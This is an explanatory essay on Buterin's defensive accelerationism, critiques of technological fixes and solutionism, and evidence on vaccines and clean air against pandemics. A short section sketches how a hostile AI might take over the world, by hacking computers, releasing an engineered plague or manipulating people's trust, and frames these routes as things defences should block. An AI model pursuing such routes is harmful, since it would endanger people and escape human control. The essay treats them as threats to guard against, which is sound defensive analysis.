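# Technological solutionism and defensive accelerationism: which AI-era threats can new technology meet?

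## What defensive accelerationism proposes

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a doctrine about which technologies a society should develop first. Its adherents want to speed up inventions that make protection easier than attack, and they favor inventions that spread power rather than concentrate it. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023 as an answer to the dangers of powerful new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). The doctrine is open to the older charge of "technological solutionism", critics' name for the habit of treating political and social problems as if engineers could solve them.

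### A reply to the techno-optimists

Buterin wrote the founding essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), in reply to a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Andreessen wanted markets to build more technology, faster. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers with much the same message. Buterin spends a good part of his reply, which Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words, agreeing with Andreessen. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but they are small compared with the overall rise. He concludes that delaying a useful technology by even a decade does great harm.

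Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about the direction of technology, because he thinks markets left to themselves will not pick the right inventions. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern about the climate moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he explained the difference with a cartoon of a traveller on a road with a bear behind him. In the pure optimist's version, the only road leads to a bright castle, so the only mistake is to walk slowly. The pessimist's version has no bear, and the road leads to a dark castle. Buterin's version keeps the bear and adds a fork in the road, with one branch leading to each castle.

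Buterin thinks the fork matters most for AI. Most inventions are tools, but he regards AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at around 10 per cent (8 or 9 per cent when 80,000 Hours asked him again the next year). He also fears a dictatorship that nobody can escape. Past despots ruled large countries badly because they could not watch everyone at once. With AI to interpret the surveillance, he argues, a board of five people might control a whole country. The essay found readers on both sides of a bitter quarrel, probably because it takes both fears seriously. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, believed it was the only text that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI doom had shared with approval. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) likewise credited Buterin with joining ideas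 that people often think are in tension.

### Offence, defence and free government

The central concept is the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defend, given the technology available. Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for any act against other people's interests that they feel they have to react to. A vaccine or a better lock shifts the balance toward defence, while a cheaper way to make a dangerous virus shifts it toward offence.

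Buterin wants defence to be easy for political reasons as well as for safety, and the political argument is the more distinctive one. He argues that a small community that can easily defend itself can refuse a stronger neighbour's demands without seeking anyone's protection, so power can stay local. When attack is easy, everyone is exposed, and people turn to a protector who is then hard to remove. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), his restatement of the doctrine, he says that a world favouring offence would probably go through a period of general war and then be ruled by the strongest.

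His evidence is mostly geographical. Switzerland gives its cantons a lot of power and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived partly because mountains are hard for armies to cross. The stateless peoples of Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe. He chose these examples to fit the claim, and he grants that political skill also helped Switzerland. He also concedes, elsewhere in *My techno-optimism*, that places beyond a ruler's reach can fall to local strongmen who steal and oppress. Easy defence would protect them too. The claim is plausible as a tendency, but establishing it as a law would take much more evidence. It is also unclear whether anything will stop a virus or a forged video the way terrain stops armies.

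Buterin also argues that better defences reduce the need for coercion. Governments have less reason to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to punish people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. He came to value this through his own experiment with Gitcoin, a fund for software projects that distributed matching money according to how donors gave. Some of the highest earners were Twitter personalities whom part of the community disliked, so Buterin proposed letting donors pay to *reduce* a project's share. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are reasonably good at rewarding what they like but very bad at agreeing on what to punish, and that defences are worth having when they spare such groups from having to agree on punishment.

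The "d" in d/acc stands for several words: defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The last refers to "differential technology development", an older idea from the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). Its proponents recommend advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Sorting technologies this way is not always possible. Buterin counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, though the two share much of their science, and he accepts that a technology's classification may change with the time horizon. He treats such ambiguous cases as marginal, but the ambiguity seems more central for AI, which can help to write both an attack and the repair.

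### The four fields

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then splits each in two.

Large-scale physical defence includes anti-missile systems, but he considers resilient infrastructure more underrated. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not the blasts, so the means to live without long supply chains count as defence. He also cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected.

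Biological defence, which works on the small scale, covers air filters, ultraviolet light that disinfects the air, cheap tests, early detection through wastewater, and vaccines that local facilities can make from published instructions. Buterin also supports such projects through Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. Balvi funds them on condition that they are open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and copy the designs.

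The two fields in the world of bits differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with clear cases, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet. Its tools include security chips in phones, browsers that isolate one program from another, and zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove a fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. Information defence is for disputes where the attacker is harder to name, such as whether a post is misleading. For these, Buterin favours Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts, and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He admits that the category is somewhat forced, since several of these tools help well-meaning people reach agreement, which is valuable but not obviously defence against anybody.

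### Three roads he rejects

In *d/acc: one year later* Buterin sharpens the doctrine by dropping one of its parts at a time and asking what goes wrong.

Accelerationism without the defensive part means spreading AI and other powerful tools as widely and quickly as possible. Buterin says this might prevent one faction from ruling the world, but where conditions favour attack, it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He also does not expect a balance among many competing AIs to last. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he reasons that if two systems both double in power every year, the ratio between them stays constant. If each doubling comes faster than the last, the system that is slightly ahead doubles sooner and its lead widens. If progress comes in one sudden leap, the first system to make it may take everything.

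Without decentralisation, defence would be under central control. In the extreme version, which Buterin takes from a published thought experiment, everyone wears a tag that uploads sound and video for machines to inspect. He objects that the danger often starts at the centre. For example, he says that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the disease travels through the air. He had also asked his social-media followers, in nine polls, whether they would rather see advanced AI controlled by a single body with a ten-year lead or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won every poll, whichever company, government or international body he named as the monopolist. The polls were small and the respondents chose themselves, so they show little about general public opinion, but they do show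 that people who follow such questions had little trust in any single body to control AI.

The remaining option is to slow technology down while keeping defence and decentralisation. Buterin objects that this would forgo progress, and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He allows for exceptions, such as the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not believe that they can last forever.

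This second objection describes a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and helps produce a result that is worse for all of them. At a concert, for example, one person stands up to see better, those behind must stand too, and everyone ends up standing with no better view than before. Buterin uses the problem as an argument against slowing down, but it is equally an argument for finding ways to sustain restraint. Much of the disagreement about d/acc is over which of these conclusions to draw.

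### Who pays for defence

A related difficulty is that many defences are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid and so tend to be undersupplied. A street lamp lights the way for households that refused to contribute as well as for those that paid, and if enough households refuse for that reason, there will be no lamp. Buterin uses a similar working definition: projects that are valuable to very large groups but have no obvious business model.

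The doctrine makes the shortage worse, as he acknowledges. Companies usually earn money by controlling access to what they make, and d/acc aims to have as few points of control as possible. He wrote in 2025 that the leading projects in most of its fields, vaccines included, were proprietary. His remedy is to invent better ways of funding. In one of them, "deep funding", jurors compare two projects' contributions to a third, so they do not have to say what a project is worth to humanity. People answer that kind of question badly. In a well-known study, respondents offered roughly 80 dollars to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Each juror sees only a small random sample of the comparisons. Competing AI models fill in the rest, and the organisers combine the models according to how well they match the jurors' answers. The scheme might improve how a budget is divided, but it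 does not by itself provide a source for the large budget that worldwide defence against pandemics or hacking requires.

### How an AI would take over

Buterin connects this to AI by asking how an AI might take over the world. He names three routes, each with its own field of defence. An AI might hack our computers (cyber defence), release an engineered plague (biological defence), or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another (information defence). The approach tries to remove the means by which a bad AI could take over, so it does not depend on making every AI well-behaved or on good people being in charge of AI.

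All three routes are attacks, but Buterin also fears an outcome that involves no attack. In *My techno-optimism* he worries that people might live comfortably among superintelligent machines (machines that greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work) and matter no more than pets. He suggests building AI as a tool that extends human thought, then connecting people and AI more closely through brain-computer interfaces, and eventually merging them. A year later he conceded that this suggestion had felt disconnected from the case for defence. It is also by far the most speculative part of the programme, and someone can accept the air filters and the secure software without it.

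### What he leaves to rules

Buterin's 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, emphasises building defensive technologies rather than giving governments control of AI, as the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, said in its newsletter summary. But he has never claimed that technology is enough. He writes that defensive solutions "don't work in all domains" and accepts some government intervention where cultural pressure fails. He also asks whether agreements to ban research on extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing a few companies to do it.

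By 2025 he was more specific. He granted that the strongest criticism he had received was that defences may take longer to build than the AI they are meant to withstand. He proposed legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause industrial AI chips worldwide. He called both measures stopgaps to allow time for building the defences. His programme now relies on technology for lasting protection, but may need law and international agreement first.

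### The position in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic and champions e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The programme notes for the original broadcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, describe e/acc as pushing progress forward as fast as possible and d/acc as accelerating with more care, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. On 9 April a16z, the venture-capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, republished the recording on its site as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet's summary, Buterin said that human-level AI in eight years would be safer than in four. He reportedly added that a delay of four years was worth having and one of four hundred years was unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path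 at all. If the summary is accurate, he had come to favour delay more than the 2023 essay suggests.

Buterin also adopted the new phrase "sanctuary technologies" for free, open-source tools with which people can live, work, communicate and cooperate while withstanding outside pressure. In a post of 3 March 2026, which Blockchain Commons, a digital identity group, quotes at length, he asked Ethereum's developers to see themselves as part of a wider effort to build such tools. One purpose is to prevent any side from completely winning the struggle for power in cyberspace. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), an interview posted in May, uses the phrase again, and the accompanying summary describes sanctuary technologies as systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away freedom or agency.

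This is recognisably the same programme, with protection now more prominent than speed. Buterin's examples include Signal (an encrypted messaging service), AI models that run on a person's own computer, Community Notes and, once again, Starlink. Blockchain Commons objects to Starlink because a single corporation owns it, so the service widens people's freedom today but the owner could end that at any time. The objection applies equally to d/acc, since Buterin had used Starlink as a model of physical defence in 2023. A defensive technology can still leave its users dependent on one company, and Buterin offers no general rule for choosing between defence and decentralisation when they conflict.

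## The charge of solutionism and how to test it

The hope that an invention can spare people from changing their behavior is much older than d/acc. Howard Scott, who led a group of American technocrats after the First World War, liked to tell a story about streetcars. Passengers kept falling from crowded running boards and hurting themselves, and laws, policing and public education had not stopped this. Scott told a newspaper: "The engineers solved it easily. They built cars that didn't have platforms." Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, describes how Scott's movement reprinted the story on postcards and placards for decades. Much of the dispute about d/acc is over how many of today's dangers can be engineered away like this.

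### Weinberg's question

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). He argued for such fixes the next year in a speech, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). By "social engineering" he meant the laws, moral appeals, schooling and organisations that societies use to try to change people's motives.

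Weinberg defines a social problem as one that exists because many people, each acting individually, behave in a socially unacceptable way, such as driving carelessly or wasting water. Solving it means persuading or forcing a great many of them to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg says setting up the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore asks how far a society can get round its social problems by turning them into technological ones.

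Weinberg's definition of a fix has a strong form, in which the invention eliminates the problem without changing anyone's attitudes, and a weak form, in which it changes the problem enough to make a solution more feasible. The intrauterine contraceptive device fits the weak form. A woman must stay motivated every day for the pill to work, but she has to decide only once to use the device. Some persuasion is still necessary, and Weinberg admits that the device meets only part of the problem where men measure their manliness by how many children they have.

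Weinberg's candidate for the strong form was nuclear desalination. Southern California was short of water, and the usual remedies were to take it from someone else or to make people use less. If reactors could turn seawater into cheap fresh water, nobody would have to lose a share or give up a green lawn. Weinberg had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would operate on many of the world's dry coasts within ten to twenty years. They were never built on anything like that scale. The fix was logically sound but depended on a technology that did not yet exist at the necessary price.

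Weinberg concedes nearly everything that his critics later held against him. He writes that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable and to replace one social problem with another, and he applies this to his own most provocative example, the peace imposed by the hydrogen bomb. He also accepts that putting a fix into effect takes social action. He agrees with the social engineers that technology will never replace their work, but he argues that it can give them more options and, above all, more time, so that a society can change gradually instead of violently.

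Weinberg wanted technology to contain a problem until there was a political solution, whereas Buterin's 2025 proposals would use legal liability, and if necessary a pause in computing, to hold AI back until engineers have built the defences. A critic of technological fixes might accept Weinberg's approach and still object to Buterin's, because its lasting solution is technological.

### Morozov's different target

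The writer Evgeny Morozov took the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where it was already an insult, and applied it to Silicon Valley in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he defines it as recasting complex social situations as neat problems with computable solutions, or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise.

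Morozov insists that the charge of solutionism is more than the familiar complaint about technological fixes. People who make that complaint accept that there is a problem and doubt the tool, while Morozov doubts that there is a problem at all. He thinks solutionists presume problems without investigating them, and that the inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity they want to remove are often "virtues in disguise". A secret ballot, for example, is opaque on purpose.

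Weinberg unintentionally gave Morozov some support. In his 1966 speech, Weinberg said that a beautiful technological solution often helps people focus on the problem it solves, and he doubted that anyone would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as the answer. He seems to have counted this in technology's favour. Morozov would see it as the error itself, because people had settled on a solution before properly examining the problem.

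Morozov's main example in the excerpt is online education. New companies were offering courses to hundreds of thousands of students who never met a teacher, and one of them, Coursera, graded work by averaging the marks given by five randomly chosen fellow students. This may work well for passing on facts, but Morozov argues that if education means learning to think critically, the companies have solved a different problem but still call it education. He cites the president of Williams College, who said that the best predictor of students' intellectual success there was how much personal contact they had with professors.

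Morozov says the two kinds of education could exist side by side if administrators did not have to watch their costs. Since they do, the method that produces the most graduates per dollar is likely to win. A cheap fix can therefore take support away from a more demanding and more worthwhile reform. This mechanism is plausible, but Morozov illustrates it without measuring how often it occurs.

He accepts that many of the problems solutionists take up, including climate change, are urgent, but he wants different responses to them. His most original point, that some apparent problems are virtues in disguise, is a weak objection to much of d/acc, since hardly anyone thinks that of an engineered plague. It is a stronger objection where Buterin himself finds it hard to say who the attacker is, as in disputes over misleading posts.

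### Four claims that need different evidence

The charge of solutionism can mean that engineers have defined the problem wrongly, that their fix does nothing, that it makes matters worse, or that it displaces political action that would have achieved more. Critics often treat these as a single claim, but proving one does not prove the others.

Whether someone has defined a problem wrongly depends on whose problem it is, so the useful evidence is how the people affected would describe their situation. In his speech, Weinberg mentioned the idea of giving air conditioners and free electricity to every Black family in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, on the theory that race riots follow hot, humid weather. He called the idea fanciful, but Johnston reports that he went on to lobby for air-conditioning in the slums. Even if the plan had stopped the riots, it would not have addressed whatever the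 residents were angry about. Johnston warns that people who accept a fix may fail to notice that a company or a government has defined both the problem and the solution for them. He also reports the philosopher Arne Naess's objection that fixes tend to protect existing ways of life, because their designers judge what is reasonable by those ways of life.

The claim that a fix does nothing can be tested by measuring its effects. Filters, for example, did not make cigarettes safe, although Johnston says Weinberg thought they were obviously better than laws or health campaigns to make people stop smoking. Many countries reduced smoking with taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free buildings, which are social engineering in Weinberg's sense.

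To show that a fix makes things worse, a critic has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is a useful example, although the fix is only a default setting on a form. It gets more employees to save. But Sunstein (2022) reports in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* that the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that total savings can fall, because the default contribution is often only 3 per cent of pay. Suppose that 60 of 100 equally paid employees would have chosen to save 6 per cent, and that under automatic enrolment 90 of them accept 3 per cent. Participation rises by half, but total savings fall by a quarter. Researchers can test whether real employees behave this way.

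Displacement is the hardest of the four to establish, since the critic must show that a better reform was possible and that the fix hindered it. The closest evidence concerns "nudges", small changes in how institutions present choices that leave people as free to choose as before. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, cite two studies, one co-authored by Loewenstein, as evidence that nudges may reduce support for more substantial policies. They add that companies have long promoted individual remedies for problems that regulation could address. British Petroleum, for instance, spent heavily on popularising the personal carbon footprint.

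Sunstein questioned Loewenstein's study because it relied on a survey. Chater and Loewenstein answered that every method has limits and that Sunstein uses surveys himself. Sunstein also points out that a small measure may help a larger one along, as graphic warnings on cigarette packets might encourage cigarette taxes. Chater and Loewenstein allow for this too, and do not object to nudges that work and leave support for deeper reform intact. Their evidence should also be applied to d/acc with caution, because a nudge tries to change individual behaviour, whereas a technological fix such as the redesigned streetcar takes behaviour as given and changes the surroundings. Both leave laws and institutions alone, so the worry about losing support for deeper reform can extend to technological fixes, but an air filter may not affect voters in the same way as a nudge.

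### Why Hirschman distrusted these arguments

Morozov acknowledges that many of his objections fit the economist Albert Hirschman's classification of the arguments used by opponents of reform. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) distinguishes three theses. According to the perversity thesis, a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. According to the futility thesis, it will leave the deep structure of society untouched. According to the jeopardy thesis, it will endanger a precious earlier achievement.

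Two of the claims against technological fixes exactly match Hirschman's perversity and futility arguments. The displacement claim resembles his jeopardy argument, except that the fix endangers a reform that nobody has won yet. The complaint about wrongly defined problems has no counterpart in Hirschman's scheme, and it owes less to the older tradition than any other part of Morozov's case.

Hirschman traced the perversity thesis, the claim that a reform will achieve precisely the opposite of its aim, from Edmund Burke on the French Revolution to American attacks on welfare in the 1980s. He thought people used it far more often than the facts justified. The argument is simple, devastating if true, and flattering to whoever makes it, since everyone else appears not to understand what they are doing. It draws on the idea of unintended consequences, which thinkers of the Scottish Enlightenment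 stressed because such consequences showed how uncertain social life is. But anyone who makes the argument about a reform is claiming to know the result in advance, which fits badly with that uncertainty.

Hirschman argued that side effects usually reduce a benefit without cancelling it. Seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some accidents, but total deaths are still quite unlikely to rise. He had also checked a claim, made by Colombian commentators on both left and right, that a 1936 land reform had only led landowners to evict their tenants. He concluded from the historical record that they had defamed the law and that it had done a good deal of useful work.

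He did not deny that perverse effects occur, and he noted that progressives use the same arguments when they are out of power. Calling an argument reactionary does little to settle whether it is true, as a dispute over nudges shows. Sunstein accuses Chater and Loewenstein of reactionary rhetoric for saying that nudges are weak and may backfire. They reply that pointing out a failure is not reactionary when the failure is real.

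Hirschman thought perverse effects would be rare partly because governments make policy in small, repeated steps, which gives them a good chance of noticing and correcting mistakes. That reasoning holds for seat belts, but it is much weaker for the dangers that concern Buterin, such as an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI, where the first serious test of a defence might also be the last. A critic who argues that such a defence would have perverse effects still needs some evidence, but should not have to wait for a long run of results.

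### Real devices and ideal politics

The best general reply to the critique is that it often compares a real device, faults included, with a political remedy that is assumed to work as planned. Political remedies fail too, and Hirschman himself recounts an example. In 1834 English reformers, convinced that relief for the poor produced poverty, restricted it to workhouses meant to deter people from applying. The workhouses caused a scandal so severe that it discredited the reformers' theory for a long time.

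Closures, masks and distancing made up much of the alternative to vaccines during the Covid pandemic. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke observes that these measures proved highly divisive and that social change is sometimes practically impossible to achieve through policy. The economist Richard Thaler has made a similar case for nudges. According to Chater and Loewenstein's account of their arguments with him, he thinks American politics is so broken that deep reform has no realistic chance, so small tools like nudges are among the few available.

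Thaler's point is easy to abuse, since people who give up on reform help to make it impossible. The opposite mistake is to compare real politics with an ideal device. Weinberg did this when he compared disputes over California's water with desalination plants that existed mainly as forecasts. A fair comparison uses the likely performance of each and includes the political effort the device requires, since someone has to pay for it and often someone has to make others adopt it.

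### Nielsen's objections to d/acc

Morozov wrote ten years before Buterin's first essay on d/acc, so the case against d/acc has to draw partly on the general literature and on Buterin's own readers. Michael Nielsen published notes on the 2023 essay within days of its release. He calls Buterin's vision terrific and shares his unease about slowing technology down, but several of his reservations come close to the charge of solutionism.

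Nielsen points out that much human progress has come from social ideas, such as voting and civil rights. Technology sometimes helped by creating abundance and sometimes got in the way. He assumes Buterin knows this but wants to state it explicitly. Progress may also mean giving up a technology. Societies have abandoned or restricted asbestos, the insecticide DDT, and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and Nielsen thinks people are quite good at making such decisions, even when very profitable industries stand to lose.

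The phase-out of CFCs is evidence against Buterin's view that restraint is unstable, but it does not refute it, because manufacturers had substitutes and a country that kept using CFCs gained no decisive advantage over its neighbours. Restraint is harder to sustain when whoever abandons it may become more powerful than everyone else.

Nielsen also objects that, for most people, technology is something others do to them, however much they benefit from it. Open designs help less than their supporters suppose. His web browser is open source, so he could in principle rewrite it, but like nearly everyone he uses it as it comes. This is a problem for the decentralised part of d/acc, because even if anyone may inspect an air filter's plans or a program's code, the few who understand them will still make the decisions. Weinberg had noticed something similar in his own field. In a later remark that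 Johnston quotes, he wrote that nuclear energy seemed to do best where the political structure was elitist.

Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. He argues that humanity has usually dealt with threats through a feedback loop in which worse dangers provoke stronger responses. He approves of d/acc, which he reads as an attempt to strengthen that loop. But if recipes for ruin exist, the only sensible protection may be to avoid discovering them, and a programme for building faster offers no way to do that. Nobody knows whether they exist, but if they do not, Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible.

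### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

In 2008, science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* for judging where a technological fix is likely to work. They developed the rules by contrasting vaccination with the teaching of reading. Both are important and have attracted much research, but only vaccination uses a technology that reliably does the job, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, a summary from Sarewitz's university.

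Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship between problem and solution. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing disease, so it works even in an American health system they call "notoriously dysfunctional". A method of teaching reading determines much less of the result. Improvement is far more difficult where knowledge has to work through training, incentives and organisations.

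The second rule requires that people can judge the effects by relatively uncontroversial criteria. Pielke gives the example of polio in the United States, which had almost 58,000 cases in its worst year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Results this clear let parents, doctors, schools and insurers coordinate without first agreeing on much else. No method of teaching reading has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of greater effectiveness even over a century. Their example also supports the reply to Morozov, since the lack of a good technology has not made the social methods work.

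According to the third rule, research is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core more than two hundred years ago, before anyone understood the theory behind it, and later researchers could build on it. Weinberg's desalting plants were a poor bet in 1966 by this rule. When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson would still allow research on it, but they want its sponsors to describe the work honestly as a long-term search with a significant chance of failure.

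Their explanation of why good fixes succeed differs from Morozov's account of why fixes are dangerous. According to a passage that Pielke quotes, a successful fix helps to solve a problem while people keep "the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other solutions. Buterin values defence for much the same reason, because it doesn't require groups to agree on whom to punish. Anyone who wanted those values to change will see such a fix as an evasion.

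Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules in their original form as a broad heuristic, and propose using them as a screening step within a larger process of choosing technologies. That seems right, particularly for defence, where the rules are harder to apply for two reasons. First, an attacker, unlike a child learning to read, studies the defence and looks for a way past it, so a cause-and-effect relationship that holds this year may fail the next. Second, success against a rare catastrophe is hard to measure, because nobody can count engineered plagues that did not occur the way they could count falling polio cases.

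### Whose effort counts

A device can pass all three rules and still fail to protect a society because too few people adopt it. The number of people who must adopt it depends on how individual efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods whose level equals the largest individual contribution, the sum of all contributions, or the smallest contribution. For defences, these are the best-shot, additive and weakest-link cases.

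Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into protecting themselves against a shared danger. If they are searching for a design that all can copy, only the best attempt matters, so each gets a protection of 9. If they are removing a pollutant from a shared sea, their efforts add up to 16. If each is building a section of one sea wall, water comes in over the lowest section, so the protection is 2. The table also shows the result when one country adds 3 units.

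| How efforts combine | Efforts of 2, 5 and 9 | Strongest adds 3 | Weakest adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot (maximum) | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Additive (sum) | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The levels in different rows are not comparable because they measure different things, such as sea walls and clean water. The important difference between the rows is whose extra effort helps. In a best-shot defence, one rich and willing country can protect everyone, and the politics is mainly about who pays and who gets access. In an additive defence, every contribution helps, but each country is tempted to leave the work to the others. In a weakest-link defence, the strongest country could double its own spending and gain nothing, so it would do better to help or put pressure on the weakest. Buterin's hope of spreading protection without central control is therefore most realistic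 for best-shot defences, provided whoever succeeds shares the result.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) also considers mutual restraint, where the parties have to refrain from doing something. In such cases there may be nothing to build. Suppose each of the three countries can take a risky step that earns it 3 units but does 2 units of damage to every country, itself included. Whatever the others do, a country is 1 unit better off taking the step than not taking it. But if all three take it, each gains 3 units and loses 6, which leaves them all 3 units worse off than if none had. Buterin cites this kind of collective-action problem as an argument against slowing down.

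A defensive technology can sometimes remove it. If better protection cut the damage from each step to half a unit, all three countries could go ahead and each would end up 1.5 units better off, with no treaty and no change of motives. That would be a technological fix in Weinberg's strong form, and it is what supporters of d/acc hope to achieve. But in this example, the protection must cut the damage from each step to below 1 unit. If the damage falls only to 1.5, every country still has a reason to go ahead, and together they still lose.

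Partial protection may even undermine a working agreement. At the original level of damage, a penalty of 1.2 units would have deterred each country from taking the step, because the private gain was only 1. Once the damage falls to 1.5, the private gain rises to 1.5, so the penalty no longer deters anyone, and all three countries end up worse off than they were under the agreement without any defence. They could restore the agreement by raising the penalty, and technology might help again by detecting who had broken the rules, but the countries would still have to agree to impose the higher penalty.

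## Pandemics: vaccines and clean indoor air

A vaccine or an air filter works the same way whether a virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or somebody who built it on purpose. A society that prepared for a plague engineered by an AI would also be better protected against influenza and the next Covid. The case for these defences therefore does not depend on forecasts about AI. It can also draw on a lot of evidence, because governments gave Covid vaccines to billions of people, and researchers have since installed air cleaners and ultraviolet lamps in schools and care homes.

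### How each defence interrupts infection

A vaccine exposes the immune system to part of a pathogen, or carries instructions for making that part, so that the body responds faster to a later infection. Vaccinated people are less likely to fall seriously ill. They may also pass on less virus, which protects unvaccinated people.

Clean air works earlier, by reducing how much virus people breathe in. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration pushes air through a dense material that traps particles, usually a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter. Ultraviolet light damages the microbes in airborne particles so that they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm eyes and skin, so installers enclose them or aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the skin, so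 the lamps can shine into an occupied room if they stay within exposure limits.

With all three methods, the concentration of live virus in a well-mixed room settles at the level where removal matches what an infected person breathes out. Doubling the rate of removal therefore halves the concentration. Cleaning the air does little to stop people from infecting each other by touch or by coughing in each other's faces. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, know of no data on how much each route of transmission contributes, which makes the benefits of clean air hard to predict.

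Someone engineering a virus could try to make it escape existing vaccines, but would find it much harder to make it escape an air filter, which catches particles whatever they contain.

### A vaccine in under a year

The first reports of an unknown illness in Wuhan appeared at the end of December 2019. On 8 December 2020 a British hospital gave the first Covid vaccine outside a clinical trial, and a year later about 56 per cent of the world's population had received at least one dose. Pielke attributes this speed partly to the decades researchers had already spent on messenger RNA, the technology behind several of the vaccines. Covid vaccines thus met Sarewitz and Nelson's condition that a good fix should build on an existing technical core. A vaccine against a pathogen from a less familiar family might take longer to develop.

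The best-known estimate of how many lives the vaccines saved comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They modelled the epidemic in each of 185 countries and territories, leaving out China, and fitted the model to the number of deaths to infer how fast the virus was spreading at each point. They then ran the model without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccination saved 14.4 million lives in its first year. Because many countries record deaths badly, they repeated the exercise with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The estimate rose to 19.8 million, or 63 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

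A later estimate is about an eighth as large. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues concluded in 2025 that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. They divided the population into groups, mainly by age, and for each group multiplied the number of people by the share who would have caught the virus, the risk that an infection would kill, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. They estimated that more than half of the lives were saved after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, so the gap between the two estimates is even wider for the period that Watson and colleagues studied.

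One explanation, quoted in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, is that the early models assumed more effective vaccines, protection that faded less and a deadlier infection. Assumptions about a world without vaccines matter too. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread, with unvaccinated people mixing as freely as people did in reality. But countries such as the United Kingdom lifted restrictions because most adults had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept their restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home.

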